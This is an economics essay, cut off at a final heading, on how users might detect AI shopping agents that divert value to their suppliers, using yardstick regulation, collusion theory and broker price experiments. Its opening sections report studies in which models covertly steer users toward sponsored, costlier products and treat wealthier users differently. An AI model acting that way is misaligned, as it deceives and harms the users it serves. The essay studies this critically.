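# Using AI agents from rival suppliers to check each other, and the risk that they collude

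## Why an agent that beats every benchmark may still divert value

An AI agent is a software system that acts for someone. It might search for a product, negotiate the price and pay, all with little supervision. People who hire estate agents, stockbrokers or lawyers already face the problem that the agent knows the job better than they do and can use that knowledge for its own benefit. (The word *agent* here covers people and firms as well as AI systems.) With an AI agent, the worry is mostly about its supplier, the company that builds and runs it, because that company may earn money from what the agent recommends or buys.

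A user can check an agent by giving a comparable task to a competing supplier's agent and seeing which does better. But if all suppliers divert a similar share of the value, whether by agreement or because they face the same incentives, the comparison won't reveal it. Whether they would do so depends largely on competition, and much of the evidence comes from markets older than AI.

Agents that trade for people already exist. In Anthropic's trial *Project Deal*, they post listings, haggle and close deals, and their users then meet to swap the goods. Suppose such an agent negotiates its user's rent, buys her insurance and invests her savings better than any human professional or older software could. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, an article from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a milder case. The agent saves the user hours of work and gets a price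 she is happy with, but she cannot see whether it was the best offer available or whether the agent has a reason to favour sponsored products.

She cannot see *surplus diversion*, which is value that the agent could have delivered to her but steered to its supplier or the supplier's partners. For example, the agent might book a more expensive flight on an airline that pays a commission, or choose an investment fund with slightly higher charges. A fee that she knowingly pays is not diversion.

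An agent may divert value for ordinary commercial reasons. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that suppliers may give agents away and make their money from advertising, as search engines do. They also distinguish an agent that the user brings from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a shop or platform lends to its visitors and which may steer them toward the platform's interests.

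Models will steer users toward a sponsored product when a company asks them to, even gently. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models choose between two flights to recommend, one of which was sponsored and nearly twice as expensive. The system prompt (the standing instructions from the company that deploys the model) suggested giving priority to sponsored airlines but did not require it. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates ranged from 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, both since superseded. The researchers wrote the instruction themselves, so the result shows that models comply with such requests, but not how many suppliers want them to.

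In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models and found a simple remedy. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. That is encouraging, but it probably depends on the better option already being on the list, since the table would leave out any flat the agent never looked for.

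A user's satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether an agent is diverting value. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 e-book readers choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the catalogue was secretly "sponsored". Readers picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when the search engine placed sponsored books near the top of its results, which is about chance, and 61.2% of the time when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. Only 22.3% of the readers in the persuasion group reported any steering. All the readers could later swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the rest. Because the sponsorship was random, the sponsored books were no worse on average, so the experiment measures steering rather than loss. Still, if readers miss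 steering on this scale, users seem unlikely to notice an agent keeping back a few per cent of the value.

### What a benchmark bounds

Suppose the best human expert achieves 700 on some task, in whatever unit the user cares about, and the agent achieves 950. The user knows she is better off with the agent than with the expert, but she doesn't know whether the agent could have achieved 951 or 1,500. The expert's result doesn't show how much value was achievable, so measuring the agent against it can't tell her how much value the agent might have diverted.

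The problem gets worse as agents improve. An agent that could deliver 1,000 can divert 300 and still match the expert's 700, while one that could deliver 2,000 can divert 1,300. Published scores can also mislead because an agent may treat groups of users differently, so a score measured on one group may not hold for another. In the flight test of Wu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to 74% of users who seemed well off and 27% of those who seemed poor.

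Some notation makes the position exact. Let $c_i$ be what agent $i$ could deliver on a task if it diverted nothing, $d_i$ what it diverts, and $\varepsilon_i$ luck, good or bad. The user receives

$$v_i = c_i - d_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

She sees $v_i$ and none of its parts. If she gives comparable tasks to agents A and B, and luck evens out, the difference between their results is

$$v_A - v_B = (c_A - c_B) - (d_A - d_B).$$

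The first bracket is A's *capability lead*, which is how much more A could deliver than B if neither diverted anything. B's result serves as a *yardstick*: the result of a comparable agent on a comparable task, used to judge another agent. (Regulators know the idea from Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, who proposed paying each regulated firm according to the costs of identical firms.) A looks at least as good as B whenever $v_A \ge v_B$, and rearranging gives

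$$d_A \le (c_A - c_B) + d_B .$$

So A can divert its entire capability lead, plus as much as B diverts, before it falls behind.

For example, suppose agent A could deliver 1,000 units of value but diverts 50, while agent B could deliver 980 but diverts 45. The user sees 950 from A, 935 from B and 700 from a human expert. She rightly picks A, which gives her the most, but she has no hint that 50 is missing. A could raise its diversion to 65 (its lead of 20 plus B's 45) before B matched it.

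If B diverts nothing, it delivers 980 and A trails by 30. To match B, A can now divert at most 20. If the user has grounds to think A is at least as capable as B, she can infer that A could have delivered at least 980, and so has diverted at least 30. A has actually diverted 50. Comparing A with B cannot reveal the other 20, because it equals A's capability lead over B.

| Case | A could deliver | A diverts | A delivers | B could deliver | B diverts | B delivers | A minus B |
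|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both divert a little | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 980 | 45 | 935 | +15 |
| B diverts nothing | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 980 | 0 | 980 | −30 |
| Both divert 200 more | 1,000 | 250 | 750 | 980 | 245 | 735 | +15 |
| A is merely less skilled | 950 | 0 | 950 | 980 | 0 | 980 | −30 |

The user sees only the two "delivers" columns. When both suppliers divert 200 more, the gap stays at 15 and both agents still beat the expert. The amount that all suppliers divert alike is *shared diversion*. Here it rises from 45 to 245, but it cancels out of every comparison among the suppliers. Adding more suppliers does not help if they divert the same amount. A single capable supplier that diverts nothing helps a great deal, because the user can require the others to match its result.

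A comparison between rival agents can therefore fail because the agents differ in skill or luck, because they collude (tacitly or explicitly), or because they divert value in similar ways without coordinating.

### Unequal skill and luck

In the table, an honest but less skilled A delivers the same value as a skilled and disloyal A when B diverts nothing. This is a practical problem because good agents can do badly for innocent reasons. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests computer-using agents in environments, including a simulated shop, whose operators have their own interests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its low setting, made the best available purchase every time until the shop placed its preferred products in sponsored slots near the top of the search results. The rate then fell to 63.3%. The agent bought one inferior product in none of 60 trials without a sponsored slot, and in 48 of 60 with one. The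 products were the shop's favourites, so the shortfall came from bad judgement and is no sign of disloyalty to the user. In the notation, gullibility lowers $c$ without changing $d$, but the user sees only the drop in $v$.

She wants the 980 whatever the reason for it, so the reason hardly matters when she is choosing an agent. It does matter if she wants to accuse a supplier, or to know whether a winning agent is also keeping something back.

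Luck is easier to deal with in principle, since it averages out over many tasks, but the number needed can be large. Suppose luck typically moves each result by 100 in either direction (one standard deviation), independently for the two agents. The user would need about 360 tasks with each agent before a gap of 15 between their average results reached the usual threshold of two standard errors, and about 90 for a gap of 30. A single user mostly won't repeat a task such as renting a flat often enough to run this test, but a supplier with millions of users has the data for it.

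### Collusion, explicit and tacit

*Explicit collusion* is coordination by communication or agreement, and antitrust law usually bans it. *Tacit collusion* is restraint among rivals without an agreement, which lasts because each expects the others to punish a deviation. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) stress that it requires no communication. Economists still call it collusion because the resulting prices may resemble a cartel's.

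The simplest model has $N$ sellers with the same product and the same costs. They all charge the same high price and split a joint profit $\pi$ equally each period. Any seller could cut its price slightly and take the whole market, earning all of $\pi$ once. The others would then cut their prices to cost permanently, and the seller that undercut them would earn nothing after that.

Whether that is worth doing depends on how much the seller cares about the future. The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one euro in the next period. Staying in line is worth

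$$\frac{\pi}{N}\,(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{\pi}{N(1-\delta)},$$

and deviating is worth $\pi$. Restraint holds if the first is at least as large as the second, which means

$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{N}.$$

Two sellers can keep up a monopoly price only if their discount factor $\delta$ is at least 0.5. Three sellers need at least 0.67, and ten need at least 0.9. Adding sellers makes the price harder to keep up because each one gets a smaller share of the profit, and so gains more by undercutting the others.

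For suppliers of AI agents, $\pi$ is the value they jointly divert. The deviator is a supplier whose agent starts passing some of that value on to users. It wins all the customers until its rivals do the same, and then there is no value left to divert.

The condition shows when tacit collusion could last, but not whether it will occur. A "period" is the time that rivals need to notice a deviation and respond. If they respond within a day and the interest rate is 10% a year, the inequality holds for more than 3,000 sellers, but it is hard to believe that so many sellers would hold a price together without communicating. They would first have to find the same price, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little basis for predicting whether an industry will reach a collusive outcome, or which one. In the model in Harrington's *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (2011), sellers understand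 that they should match a price rise but not who should lead or how far to raise prices, and their prices settle below the best they could have achieved by colluding.

When diversion is hidden, rivals may be slow to notice that a supplier has stopped diverting, and their delay in punishing it makes stopping more tempting. But users may be slow to notice too, and then the supplier gains few customers by stopping. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

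Economists measure collusion against two reference prices. The *competitive price* is the one at which no seller would gain by changing its own price in a single round, with the others' prices held fixed (the one-shot Nash equilibrium). The *monopoly price* maximises the sellers' joint profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, whose pricing algorithms learned to collude in simulation, place actual profits on a scale between the two:

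$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. $\Delta$ is the *collusion index*, which is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at full monopoly. If sellers would earn 20 each under competition and 60 under monopoly, but actually earn 50, then $\Delta$ is 0.75.

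A high $\Delta$ does not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues stress that sellers might be failing to find their best price, and that collusion in the economist's sense requires a scheme of reward and punishment that sustains the high price. Buyers can also pay well above cost when $\Delta$ is zero, because even the competitive price exceeds cost when products differ a little. In the paper's baseline market, the price-cost margin at the competitive price is about 47%. Suppliers of AI agents could likewise divert a lot of value even with a $\Delta$ of zero.

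### Similar diversion without coordination

Rivals may also divert similar amounts without colluding, because each finds it profitable for its own reasons. Each supplier is already making its most profitable choice given what the others do, so it would divert the same amount even if its rivals could never react. A tacit colluder would change how much it diverts in that case, because only the fear of punishment stops it from doing so now.

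Competition may not put an end to this, because an honest firm that exposes the others does not always win their customers. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, show how this can happen, using the example of a Hilton hotel room that costs 100 dollars to supply. Guests do not think about extras such as parking and telephone calls when they book, but end up spending 20 dollars on them. The extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised room price down to 80 dollars.

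A rival chain called Transparent now charges 100 dollars with all extras included and warns the public about Hilton's hidden charges. The guests believe the warning. But an informed guest can book Hilton's 80-dollar room and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi. If she values that inconvenience at 10 dollars, her total is 90 dollars, which is still less than Transparent's 100. The warning has therefore cost Hilton money and helped its guests, but won Transparent no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". No firm has a reason to educate the public, so the hidden charges survive even when there are many competitors and advertising is free.

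A similar problem could arise with AI agents. Suppose one supplier offers a free agent funded by commissions, and a rival sells a faithful agent for a monthly fee and advertises the difference. A user who believes the advertisement can keep the free agent and ask it for a comparison table, the remedy that Maier and colleagues found so effective. The faithful supplier has then paid to make its competitor's product more useful. The overall harm to users may be limited, because competition may return the commissions to them by making the agent free, much as it returns hidden revenue to hotel guests through cheaper rooms, though users who never learn to ask for the table would still subsidize those who do.

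The same companies may also be paying rival suppliers. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models how makers of financial and health products compete to influence advisers through disclosed commissions or hidden kickbacks. If the same airlines and insurers offer similar commissions to every agent's supplier, the agents could all favor those companies even if the suppliers don't know about each other's deals.

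*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which six sellers and a platform that ranks their products each learned by trial and error what was most profitable. The buyer was an AI shopping agent with biases that earlier studies had measured in real models, chiefly a preference for the top-ranked product. Consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, was 37.1% lower than in a market where the platform ranked by quality and the sellers did not manipulate their descriptions. Despite the title, nobody held back for fear of punishment, and Affonso says the harm requires no coordination, so by the definitions above this is a case of aligned incentives. The loss counts as diversion only if the platform supplies the agent or partners with its supplier. But if agents from different suppliers share the same bias, and Affonso cites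 evidence that several do, they all lose about the same amount, and comparing them does not reveal the loss, just as it does not reveal shared diversion.

It is important to distinguish tacit collusion from uncoordinated diversion because they need different remedies. More suppliers and easier entry weaken tacit collusion, but they do little about uncoordinated diversion, such as a hidden charge that every new supplier would also find profitable.

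The *entrant test* uses the incumbents' reaction to an independent newcomer, one that earns no commissions and has no reason to hold back, to infer whether they share a practice of diverting value. In the earlier example, A and B deliver 950 and 935. If an independent agent enters and delivers 970, and A's results then climb to 990 within a month with no new model to explain it, A was probably diverting at least 40 all along. Comparing A with B could not have revealed that figure. The test depends on users noticing the newcomer's better results and being ready to switch, since otherwise the incumbents have no reason to react. An incumbent that does not react may have had nothing to give back, or it may still be diverting value without needing to respond, like Hilton, which can leave its prices alone when Transparent opens across the street.

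## Hospitals and utilities paid by comparison with their peers

The regulator of a local monopoly, such as a water company, has much the same problem as the user of an AI agent. It can see what the company spends, but not how little the company could have spent if it had tried harder. If the regulator lets the company charge whatever its costs are, the company has no reason to reduce them. If the regulator fixes a price in advance, it has to guess what an efficient company would need.

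Shleifer proposed basing each firm's price on what comparable firms spend, so that a firm that cuts its own costs keeps the whole saving.

### Why each firm cuts its costs

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under yardstick competition*, adapted Shleifer's model for a laboratory experiment with two firms. Each firm $i$ serves its own region and chooses a unit cost $c_i$ and a price $p_i$, at which its customers buy $q(p_i)$ units. Managers dislike the work of keeping costs down, so the model gives them a benefit of slack, $B(c_i)$, which grows as costs rise (up to a point). A firm's payoff is

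$$V_i = (p_i - c_i)\,q(p_i) + B(c_i).$$

Society does best when price equals cost and $B'(c) = q(p)$. At that point, a one-unit rise in cost would benefit the managers as much as it would cost the customers, who would pay one unit more on each of their $q$ purchases.

Now suppose the regulator lets firm 1 charge at most $c_2$, and firm 2 at most $c_1$. If firm 1 lets its cost rise by one, its price does not change, so it loses one unit of margin on each of its $q(c_2)$ sales and gains $B'(c_1)$. It therefore chooses the cost at which $B'(c_1) = q(c_2)$. If both firms do this and end up with the same cost, they meet society's condition.

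In the experiment, $q(p) = 34 - p/2$ and $B(c) = 40c - c^2$, which makes firm 1's best choice $c_1 = 3 + c_2/4$. If both firms start at a cost of 20, where slack is most valuable to the managers, firm 1 does best by cutting to 8. Firm 2's best reply is 5, firm 1's reply to that is 4.25, and the two converge on 4, the efficient level. The regulator only has to observe costs and doesn't have to know the demand curve or how much the managers like slack.

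This works if the same effort would give the firms the same costs. Shleifer extended the scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. For example, if pumping water uphill adds 3 to firm 2's unit cost, the regulator can pay firm 1's cost plus 3 to firm 2, and firm 2's cost minus 3 to firm 1. A difference that the regulator can't observe will look like good or bad management, much as an unknown difference in capability distorts a comparison between agents. The firms must also choose their costs independently, and Shleifer warned that collusion could defeat the scheme.

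### Medicare and the water companies

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals under a scheme that Shleifer considered very similar to the one he proposed. A hospital receives a fixed sum for each patient, based on the patient's diagnosis rather than the hospital's spending. The rates come from average costs across the country. A hospital that treats a broken hip for less than the rate keeps the difference, and as hospitals become cheaper to run, the average falls and taxpayers share the saving. The scheme seemed to restrain spending on inpatients, and in 2000 the government extended it to outpatients.

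The diagnosis groups adjust for observable differences by comparing, for example, broken hips with broken hips. The adjustment is only as accurate as the records, which the hospital itself writes, and the hospital can gain by recording a more serious diagnosis than the patient has.

In England and Wales, the regulator Ofwat compares regional water companies when it decides how much they may charge. Its statistical models of their costs allow for conditions such as population density, and companies can argue for further allowances if their circumstances are unusual. Other countries have used similar comparisons for railways, buses and energy networks. *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) reports that efficiency improved or prices fell in several cases, but that others were less successful.

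Each merger between water companies leaves Ofwat, the water regulator, with one fewer company to compare, which makes it harder to separate bad management from bad luck or difficult terrain. British competition law therefore treats harm to Ofwat's ability to make comparisons as a ground for objecting to a large water merger. Mergers create another problem if the regulator pays every firm the industry average, because each firm's own spending is part of that average, and a bigger firm has more influence on it.

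In the model of Dijkstra and colleagues, with the values used in their experiment, firms that don't collude charge a price equal to 12 times the sum of their squared market shares. With three equal firms, the price is 4. If two of them merge, the shares become two thirds and one third, and the price rises to 6.67. If all three merge, it rises to 12, which is also the price a cartel would choose. Merging two of ten equal firms raises the price only from 1.20 to 1.44. A regulator can avoid this effect of mergers by leaving each firm's own costs out of its yardstick, as Shleifer proposed, at least until only one firm is left.

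### When the firms raise their costs together

In Potters and colleagues' model, two firms each earn a payoff of 144 when both keep their costs at the efficient level of 4. If both let their costs rise to 20, each may charge 20 and earns 400. The regulator sees no sign of a problem because the two firms' costs are identical, and the yardstick has risen along with the slack it was supposed to expose. Similarly, a user who compares two agents can't see diversion that both share.

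A firm could betray the other by cutting its cost to 8 while its price cap is still 20. It would earn 544 for one round. If the two then competed forever after, it would earn 144 a round, so collusion can last whenever

$$\delta \ge \frac{544 - 400}{544 - 144} = 0.36.$$

Paying both firms their average cost gives them a weaker incentive to cut costs, because a firm's own slack raises the price it is paid. Without collusion they settle at a cost of about 13 and earn 353. But they also gain less from colluding, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.47. So the yardstick that leaves out a firm's own costs, which performs better when firms act independently, may be easier to defeat through collusion. The Dutch energy regulator considered both kinds in 2001, and conceded that leaving out a firm's own costs removes its individual reason to manipulate the yardstick but not the group's.

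Potters and colleagues had students at Tilburg University play the game for money. Each student ran one firm and faced the same partner for 50 rounds. Sixteen pairs played with Shleifer's yardstick and 13 with the average yardstick. Partners could not talk to each other, but costs rose anyway. Under Shleifer's yardstick, costs started at about 13 and reached 18.4 by round 40, and almost 60% of all choices were 20. Pairs colluded perfectly in a mean of 27.3 of the 50 rounds under Shleifer's yardstick, compared with 11.3 under the average yardstick. Total welfare was 76% of the maximum under Shleifer's yardstick and 88% under the average yardstick, which was supposed to be worse.

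On the collusion index, where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly, managers' payoffs were about 0.8 under Shleifer's yardstick and close to 0 under the average yardstick. Managers earned just as much under the average yardstick, but the index was low because even competition under that yardstick leaves them so much slack.

The students seem to have colluded by reacting to each other's choices. Under Shleifer's yardstick, a player whose cost had been lower than the partner's raised it in the next round 58% of the time. Potters and colleagues suggest that players can easily recognize such a move as an offer to cooperate, because raising your own cost lifts your partner's price and leaves your own unchanged. Cooperation weakened in the last few rounds, as one would expect if players cooperated for the sake of later rounds.

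Dijkstra and colleagues tested four yardsticks on pairs in which one firm was twice the size of the other. The 132 students who took part could chat anonymously before every round. They played at least 20 rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Full collusion meant that both firms chose a cost of 12.

| What sets a firm's price | Predicted price without collusion | Average price | Rounds at the collusive cost |
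|---|---|---|---|
| The other firm's cost | 1.00 | 9.80 | 56.1% |
| Simple average of both costs | 6.00 | 10.99 | 71.2% |
| Average weighted by firm size | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43.4% |
| The lowest cost | 12.00 | 11.65 | 92.0% |

The result in the last row is surprising because paying every firm what the best one spends sounds demanding. It happens because the firm with the lowest cost sets its own price and would gain nothing by cutting its costs further. The model predicts a price as high as 12 even if nobody colludes, so the 92% is better evidence of a bad yardstick than of collusion.

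They then compared Shleifer's yardstick with the weighted average in five industry structures, using 423 students. Shleifer's yardstick gave slightly lower prices overall, 9.71 against 10.32, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Full collusion was equally common under both, at 52.8% of rounds. Among pairs of equal firms, the setting of the Tilburg experiment, Shleifer's yardstick gave the higher price, but the difference was not significant. The ranking that Potters and colleagues found may therefore hold only for equal pairs. Both experiments found that collusion was common. The Groningen students could talk freely and faced no fines, which probably helped them collude, but the Tilburg students colluded without talking.

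Adding firms did not reduce collusion in the Groningen experiment. Under the weighted average, three equal firms colluded fully in 71.7% of rounds and two equal firms in 56.2%. Extra sellers weaken an ordinary cartel because a seller that undercuts the others wins customers, but a water company that does so wins none. In the model of Dijkstra and colleagues, equal firms under this yardstick need a discount factor of 0.5 to sustain collusion, however many firms there are. Their later article, *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2017), concludes that adding equal firms may make collusion easier, while differences in size make it harder and lead to lower prices.

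This complicates the case against mergers. Moving from three equal firms to one large and one small should have raised the price from 4 to 6.67. In the laboratory, the average price was 11.00 with three equal firms and 10.76 with one large and one small, because the three equal firms were already colluding most of the time. This suggests that the number of comparators is a poor measure of how well a yardstick works, though I would not take it as a reason to approve mergers without scrutiny.

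### Paying a firm to break ranks

A regulator can try to turn the firms against each other. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, model two firms with the same productivity, either high or low. Both firms know which it is, and each makes a report to the regulator. When productivity is high, both can claim that it is low and collect payment for effort they never made. Each firm then gains $R$. If their reports differ, the regulator can tell that the firm reporting low productivity is lying, because a firm with low productivity would lose money by claiming that it was high.

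A heavy fine for the liar does nothing to solve the problem, because a firm that stops colluding does so by telling the truth, and the fine would fall on its partner. Telling the truth earns the firm no profit now and ends the collusion that would have earned it profit later.

Rewarding the truthful firm can work. If the reward is $A$, collusion lasts only if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge A, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{R}{A}.$$

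With $R = 10$, firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep colluding when the reward is 20, and at least 0.9 when it is 100. Firms with a discount factor of 0.95 will keep lying unless the reward exceeds 200, or 20 times the gain from a single lie. Chong and Huet doubt that a regulator could credibly promise that much. Too large a reward would also tempt firms to claim high productivity when it was low.

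They also consider auctioning the regional monopolies from time to time. If two firms have agreed to share the regions, one that bids honestly while the other sticks to the agreement wins both. When the winner is then regulated for ten periods before the next auction, the agreement breaks down for discount factors between roughly 0.5 and 0.92. With only one or two such periods, it always survives. Winning both regions is valuable partly because the regulator then has no peer to compare the winner with until the next auction.

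Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, examines what the best possible rules would achieve if firms could sign secret agreements before learning their own costs. In this model, collusion harms society only if the firms can commit to paying each other. If they can, the benefit of yardstick competition disappears as the firms' private information becomes almost perfectly correlated. This is also when a regulator could learn most about one firm's costs from another's if the firms acted independently. An earlier version, *Collusion-Proof Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 1999), contrasts the finding with work by Laffont and Martimort, in which the harm from collusion vanishes in the same limit.

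### Cartels that pay their managers to beat each other

Companies also use yardsticks when they pay a chief executive for outperforming rival firms. Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2019), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, found that cartel members were at least 60% more likely than other firms to pay for performance relative to chosen peers, even though such contracts might seem a sign of real rivalry. Their sample covers 1,868 large listed firms between 1998 and 2014, of which 105 belonged at some point to a cartel that the authorities later caught.

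Their explanation is that relative pay rewards a manager for hurting rivals, even at the firm's own expense, for instance through wasteful advertising. A cartel restrains that kind of aggression, so its members can use relative pay more safely. Relative pay was associated with higher advertising only outside cartels, which is consistent with this explanation. After the authorities broke up cartels, 9.0% of member firms dropped relative pay within a year, compared with a normal rate of 1.8%. The 9.0% is only about nine firms, so I would not rely on the exact figure. Their VoxEU column on the research, *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion*, adds that cartel membership predicts the adoption of relative pay, but not the other way round.

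This evidence is indirect, because the cartel members were not inflating a regulator's yardstick. Still, it means that a supplier's willingness to compete on published comparisons with its rivals is weak evidence that it isn't colluding with them.

### A user in the regulator's place

A user who gives agents A and B the same task is using something close to Shleifer's yardstick competition, because she judges A by B's result alone. But she can't audit a supplier's costs, whereas a regulator can inspect accounts and allow for differences such as a utility's hilly terrain or a hospital's share of patients with broken hips.

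She can take her business to the better agent. This rewards the firm that departs from the collusion, which is the useful kind of incentive in Chong and Huet's model. It may also work better here than it does for utilities, because a supplier that stops diverting value can win its rivals' users. But one person's business is worth very little compared with what a supplier could earn by diverting a little from everyone for years, so the reward only matters if many users compare agents and are prepared to switch.

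She should also be careful about how she rewards the winner. If she gives A all her tasks and stops using B, she no longer has anything to compare A with, like the regulator whose two regions are now both served by one firm. She could keep a comparison by occasionally sending B a similar task. If she only asks every agent to match the best result so far, the leader has no reason to improve on it, so she needs to offer more work for a better result.

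She can't block a merger between suppliers, auction the right to serve her, or fine anyone for colluding. If A and B are already holding back together, her best hope is a new supplier from outside the arrangement, which would also let her run the entrant test.

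## Identical stock orders placed through six brokerage accounts

A few finance professors placed the same stock order with several American brokers at the same moment and compared the results, as a user might give several AI agents the same task. They were still trading when a new supplier arrived.

When a small investor presses "buy" in a brokerage app, her broker usually passes the order to a *wholesaler*, a trading firm that sells her the shares itself. The wholesaler hopes to buy the same shares from another small investor at a slightly lower price. Four firms (Citadel, Virtu, Jane Street and G1X) handle most of these orders. Wholesalers want the orders because small investors rarely know anything the rest of the market doesn't, which makes them fairly safe to trade with. They pay many brokers a fee for sending the orders, usually a fraction of a cent per share. This *payment for order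 flow* helped most large brokers stop charging commissions in 2019.

The money comes out of the spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell. *The Retail Execution Quality Landscape* (Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner, 2023) describes how the wholesaler keeps part of the spread, often gives part to the broker, and returns part to the customer as a better price. Suppose the best prices on the exchanges are $258.80 for someone selling and $258.90 for someone buying. The wholesaler may not charge a buyer more than $258.90. If it charges $258.87, the buyer gets 3 cents of *price improvement*, which is 30% of the spread. At the midpoint of $258.85, the improvement would be 50%, and she would pay nothing for the trade beyond the value of the shares.

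She can't tell from one trade whether $258.87 was a good price. It beats the public quote, but that quote leaves out offers to trade fewer than 100 shares, and wholesalers routinely beat it. Her broker may tell her that she saved 3 cents. Huang and Schwarz (2026), in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, compare this to a receipt that shows the discount but not the amount paid. A second purchase a minute later wouldn't help, because the share price would have moved.

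### Six prices for one order

For *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025) placed 85,000 simultaneous orders through six accounts at five brokers. Most were for about $100 of shares, which they sold half an hour later. They chose 128 stocks to cover a range of prices, company sizes, volatility and trading volumes, and added some popular ones. They used their own money and lost about $23,000, according to *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (Miller, 2022).

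The round-trip cost in the table is what they lost by buying and selling, compared with doing both at the midpoint.

| Account | Price improvement (% of spread) | Round-trip cost | Payment to broker (cents per share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 47.2 | 0.07% | 0.099 |
| E*Trade | 36.1 | 0.20% | 0.180 |
| Fidelity | 35.8 | 0.23% | 0 |
| Robinhood | 26.8 | 0.31% | 0.215 |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 19.5 | 0.44% | some, amount not given |
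| Interactive Brokers Pro | 18.8 | 0.46% | 0 |
| Trading at the public quotes | 0 | 0.62% | |

All six accounts gave better prices than the public quotes, so a customer who compared her trades with those quotes would have been satisfied with any of them. Buying and then selling $8,000 of stock, which Miller gives as the size of an average retail trade, would cost about $6 at the cheapest account and $37 at the most expensive. The $31 difference is probably an overestimate for someone who mostly trades large companies, because the sample included many small stocks with wide spreads.

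Simultaneous orders matter because a share price can move by more than the few cents at issue. When two accounts buy at the same moment, the movement affects both and cancels out when their prices are compared. Likewise, the user who needed about 360 tasks with each AI agent to detect a gap of 15 would need only about 36 if nine tenths of the chance variation in results were common to both agents.

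The researchers also randomised which account went first, since the first order might push up the price for the rest and make the later brokers look worse. They spread each stock's trades randomly over the day for a similar reason. When they published their results, one of the brokers and some regulators' staff blamed the results on delays in sending the orders, but an order's place in the queue made no measurable difference.

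### A gap without a motive

Wholesalers were giving different brokers' customers different prices for the same trade. Schwarz and colleagues asked the brokers where each order had gone, to check whether prices differed because some brokers had chosen better wholesalers. On matching orders, TD Ameritrade's price improvement was larger than Robinhood's by 22.5% of the spread, and the gap was the same when both brokers had sent the order to the same wholesaler.

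Payment for order flow doesn't explain the differences in the prices the brokers obtained. Fidelity took no payment and did about as well as E\*Trade, which did. Interactive Brokers Pro also took none and came last, though it sends most orders to its own trading system or to exchanges. The payments are also too small to account for the differences. Robinhood received about a tenth of a cent per share more than TD Ameritrade, while Robinhood's customers got 3.4 cents less price improvement.

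The more likely explanation is the behavior of each broker's other customers. A wholesaler loses money if many people buy a stock from it just before the price rises, whether they are well informed or following a crowd. If one broker's customers do this more often, the wholesaler may protect itself by giving all of them worse prices. Schwarz and colleagues found that the balance of buying and selling around their trades shifted price improvement by 31 to 36% of the spread, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst accounts. They call this evidence suggestive because they couldn't see all of any broker's orders. A broker might also get better prices because it sends more orders or sends them more steadily, or worse prices because it cares more about something else, such as how its customers fare in options.

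A Robinhood customer could learn from the experiment that she would have paid less at TD Ameritrade, but not that Robinhood had put its own interests ahead of hers. Robinhood may have been less able to get her a good price, even if it kept no more for itself than TD Ameritrade did.

For options, the same method suggests a different cause: the payments brokers receive from wholesalers. Huang and Schwarz placed about 7,000 option orders through six brokers in 2024. Vanguard took no payment, and its customers received price improvement of 51.5% of the spread. Robinhood took the most, 65.8 cents per contract, and its customers received 7.2%. (Robinhood puts the figure at 9.3% for the same securities, which would still leave it last.) Across the six brokers, the correlation between payment and price improvement was −0.91, and differences in their customers' trading explained very little. Six brokers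 are too few to prove that the payments caused the bad prices, but the evidence is much stronger than it is for stocks. The researchers could find this difference between the two markets only because US brokers have to publish what wholesalers pay them. A user comparing AI agents would need similar information about commissions.

US brokers have a legal duty of "best execution", which many customers probably take to mean the best available price. Huang and Schwarz say they discovered the price differences by accident while testing a method for identifying small investors' trades. They asked an employee of the brokers' regulator how six different prices for the same order could all satisfy the duty. The employee replied that the rule was broad and that each broker could "build their own mousetrap" for judging its performance.

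### Gaps that brokers could have closed

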